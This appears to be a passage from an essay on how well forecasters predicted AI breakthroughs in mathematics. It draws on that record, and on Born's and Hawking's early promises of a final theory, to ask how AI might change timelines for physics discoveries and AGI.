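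A few forecasts were good. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind was close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem, which later turned out to be Navier–Stokes, and expected a solution within a year to a year and a half. OpenAI solved it after 20 months. A bet on DeepMind's team in Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* could therefore have lost despite being right about the problem and nearly right about the date. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* closed at 58%, far above most other forecasts. Even some well-known optimists expected slower progress than occurred. In an interview recorded in *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028*, Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim, who founded the AI mathematics company Harmonic, said they expected the Riemann hypothesis to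 be solved by 2029.

Forecasters have also predicted test scores well over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. Test scores usually rise along a visible trend that forecasters can extend, but there is no similar trend for predicting when a famous problem will be solved.

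### An error of nine years

Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is a forecasting question about when an AI will first settle a Millennium Prize Problem on its own, with the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median date was December 2033 in January 2025, June 2035 in November 2025, and December 2035 in June 2026. It moved two years later over 17 months that included the Olympiad result and the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. Only 14 to 20 people had answered, so a few new forecasters could have caused the shift.

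OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, nine years and three months before the latest median. But the question requires publication in a journal. If that takes until September 2028, the error would be seven years and three months.

A nine-year error is a bigger mistake for an event three months away than for one thirty years away, so it also helps to compare the predicted wait with the actual one. In June 2026 the forecasters expected to wait 114 months. The announcement came about three months later, so they overestimated the wait by a factor of about 38. If the event is instead a journal publication in September 2028, the actual wait would be 27 months and the factor about four.

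A forecaster could correct the date for the Yang–Mills problem in the same way. In November 2025 the median forecast was 26 and a half years away. Dividing this by 38 gives eight months, so somebody should have proved the mass gap by July 2026, but nobody has. Dividing by four gives the middle of 2032, which is still possible. The size of the correction therefore depends heavily on what counts as success in mathematics.

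### Why physics forecasts may be too slow as well

Forecasters were wrong about mathematics for reasons that could also apply to physics. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet that AI would not be able to write number theory papers on its own by 2030 that were as good as those in *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. He offered three-to-one odds, which makes sense only if he thought AI had less than a 25% chance of succeeding. He conceded in August 2026.

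Litt explains in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* that he had expected AI to do mathematics in a more human way. It lacked some of the skills mathematicians use, and he assumed it would need them. Some were easier to acquire than he expected, and others proved unnecessary because AI was so far beyond people in other respects. Physicists who say that AI lacks taste or can't choose a good question may be right, but a breakthrough could still come sooner than they expect if a system that tries thousands of mostly dull questions sometimes lands on a good one.

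The 4gravitons blogger made a different mistake. By the time of the Navier–Stokes announcement, the blogger was already sure that AI could solve hard problems, but did not expect Yang–Mills to be next, because specialists seemed unlikely to agree on what would count as a solution. In early November the blogger admitted that this expectation was probably wrong. AI makes prestigious problems more tempting, because people no longer have to spend a career becoming the right kind of expert before attempting them.

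Quantum gravity may be a harder case because it has no official statement like the one Jaffe and Witten published for the Yang–Mills problem in 2000.

### Why correcting for mathematics could overshoot

The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in technology that requires building physical equipment. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, over thirty times the actual 0.01 million. A confirmed discovery in physics often needs both AI and physical equipment, so the two errors would partly cancel in a forecast of when one will happen.

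The failed forecasts about mathematics are also weaker evidence than they seem. Most missed the same sudden improvement in AI's ability to find proofs, so they are closer to one large mistake than to a dozen separate ones. And people examine this record because mathematics is where AI did best. A forecaster who had learned from halicin, the AI-discovered antibiotic that is still not a medicine, would move their predictions later.

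An experiment on gravity suggests one way physics could be harder. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes how Sendhil Mullainathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues gave a model of orbital mechanics many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law. The model learned from the data, but the researchers found that it had produced a different incorrect law of gravity for each system. This was a specialised model, and GPT-6 Astra would recognise Newton's law. But the same problem would arise with a law that nobody has written down yet, because a model can fit the data well without finding the rule behind them.

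Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude* expects AI to be more creative than Claude predicted, but also expects both people and AI to struggle to produce more than conjectures where data are sparse.

Traders may already have overcorrected. In the week after the Riemann proof, traders on Kalshi raised the odds of somebody resolving P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the jump an overreaction. P versus NP was still open, but part of the rise may have been a response to the proofs of Valiant's conjecture, which concerns a simpler related problem. VentureBeat places those proofs in the same ten days of November as the Riemann proof.

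A more careful correction would apply only to the time a forecast allows for thinking. Suppose a physicist expects AI to need ten years to find the right explanation of dark matter, and experimenters to need five more to confirm it. If the record on mathematics suggests that AI will get there four times as fast, the ten years become two and a half and the five stay the same, so the total falls from 15 years to seven and a half. This correction would shorten nearly all of a forecast for a proof such as the mass gap, but very little of one for the discovery of a particle too heavy for any existing collider.

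### Earlier promises of a final theory

Physicists have also made bad forecasts, but they expected progress too soon. In a story Stephen Hawking liked to tell, Max Born, a founder of quantum mechanics, told visitors in 1928 that physics as they knew it would be over in six months. Paul Dirac had just found the equation for the electron, and Born expected a similar one for the proton to complete the subject. Four years later James Chadwick discovered the neutron, and physicists had to explain two new forces.

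Hawking made a similar prediction in his 1980 lecture *Is the End in Sight for Theoretical Physics?*, suggesting that physicists might have a complete theory by the end of the century. He favoured a candidate called N = 8 supergravity. Within a few years most theorists had moved on to string theory, which many expected to explain the Standard Model quickly. *The Physics Department That Slowed Down* notes that after 55 years string theory has no experimentally confirmed prediction. Metaculus users put the chance of a Nobel Prize for string theory before 2050 at 12%.

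In each case, a real mathematical success led good physicists to think that the rest would soon follow. Sam Altman's suggestion that language models might solve quantum gravity within a few years has the same weakness, since it extends a success in calculation to a subject that also lacks data. However, Born and Hawking put their hopes in particular theories, which turned out to be incomplete or wrong, whereas an optimist about AI puts them in a new kind of researcher, who can drop a failed theory and try another. Hawking considered this possibility too, and ended the lecture by saying that computers might take over theoretical physics from humans altogether.

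### What forecasts of general AI imply

Most published forecasts about AI concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the abilities of a person, and the predicted time until it arrives has been getting shorter. In August 2025, Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years, as quoted by the Forecasting Research Institute. By October 2026, he expected it within two to three years, as The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'*. Shane Legg, another founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

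LEAP's panel expects AGI much later than Hassabis and Legg do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert saw an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters expected it in 2047. Given the panel's record on mathematics, these dates are probably too late, but Hassabis and Legg's earlier dates may reflect their interest in their company's success.

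For physics, the definitions of AGI in these forecasts matter more than the dates. Legg defines Minimal AGI as a system that can do the mental work a typical person can do. Typical people don't make breakthroughs in physics, and today's models already calculate better than most physicists, so his 65% estimate implies very little about whether AI will produce a new theory. The LEAP panel's AGI would outperform nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in their jobs. A system could meet that standard in theoretical physics and still be poor at choosing problems, because that task might fall within the other 10%.

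Hassabis sets the highest standard, because he wants a system that could have derived general relativity from what people knew in 1911. If he is right about the standard and the date, AI will be able to invent theories of that depth by about 2029, and a level 4 result would probably follow within a few years. But Einstein could check his theory against existing measurements of Mercury's orbit. Even an AI as good as Einstein couldn't work out the mass of a dark matter particle if the existing data don't determine it.

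A breakthrough in physics could come before AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute also quotes Anthropic's prediction, from March 2025, that AI would equal Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by 2027, which named biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, though Litt says it still lacks many of the skills that human mathematicians use. A system with similarly uneven skills could find a better superconductor, or explain an existing one, years before anyone agrees to call it AGI.
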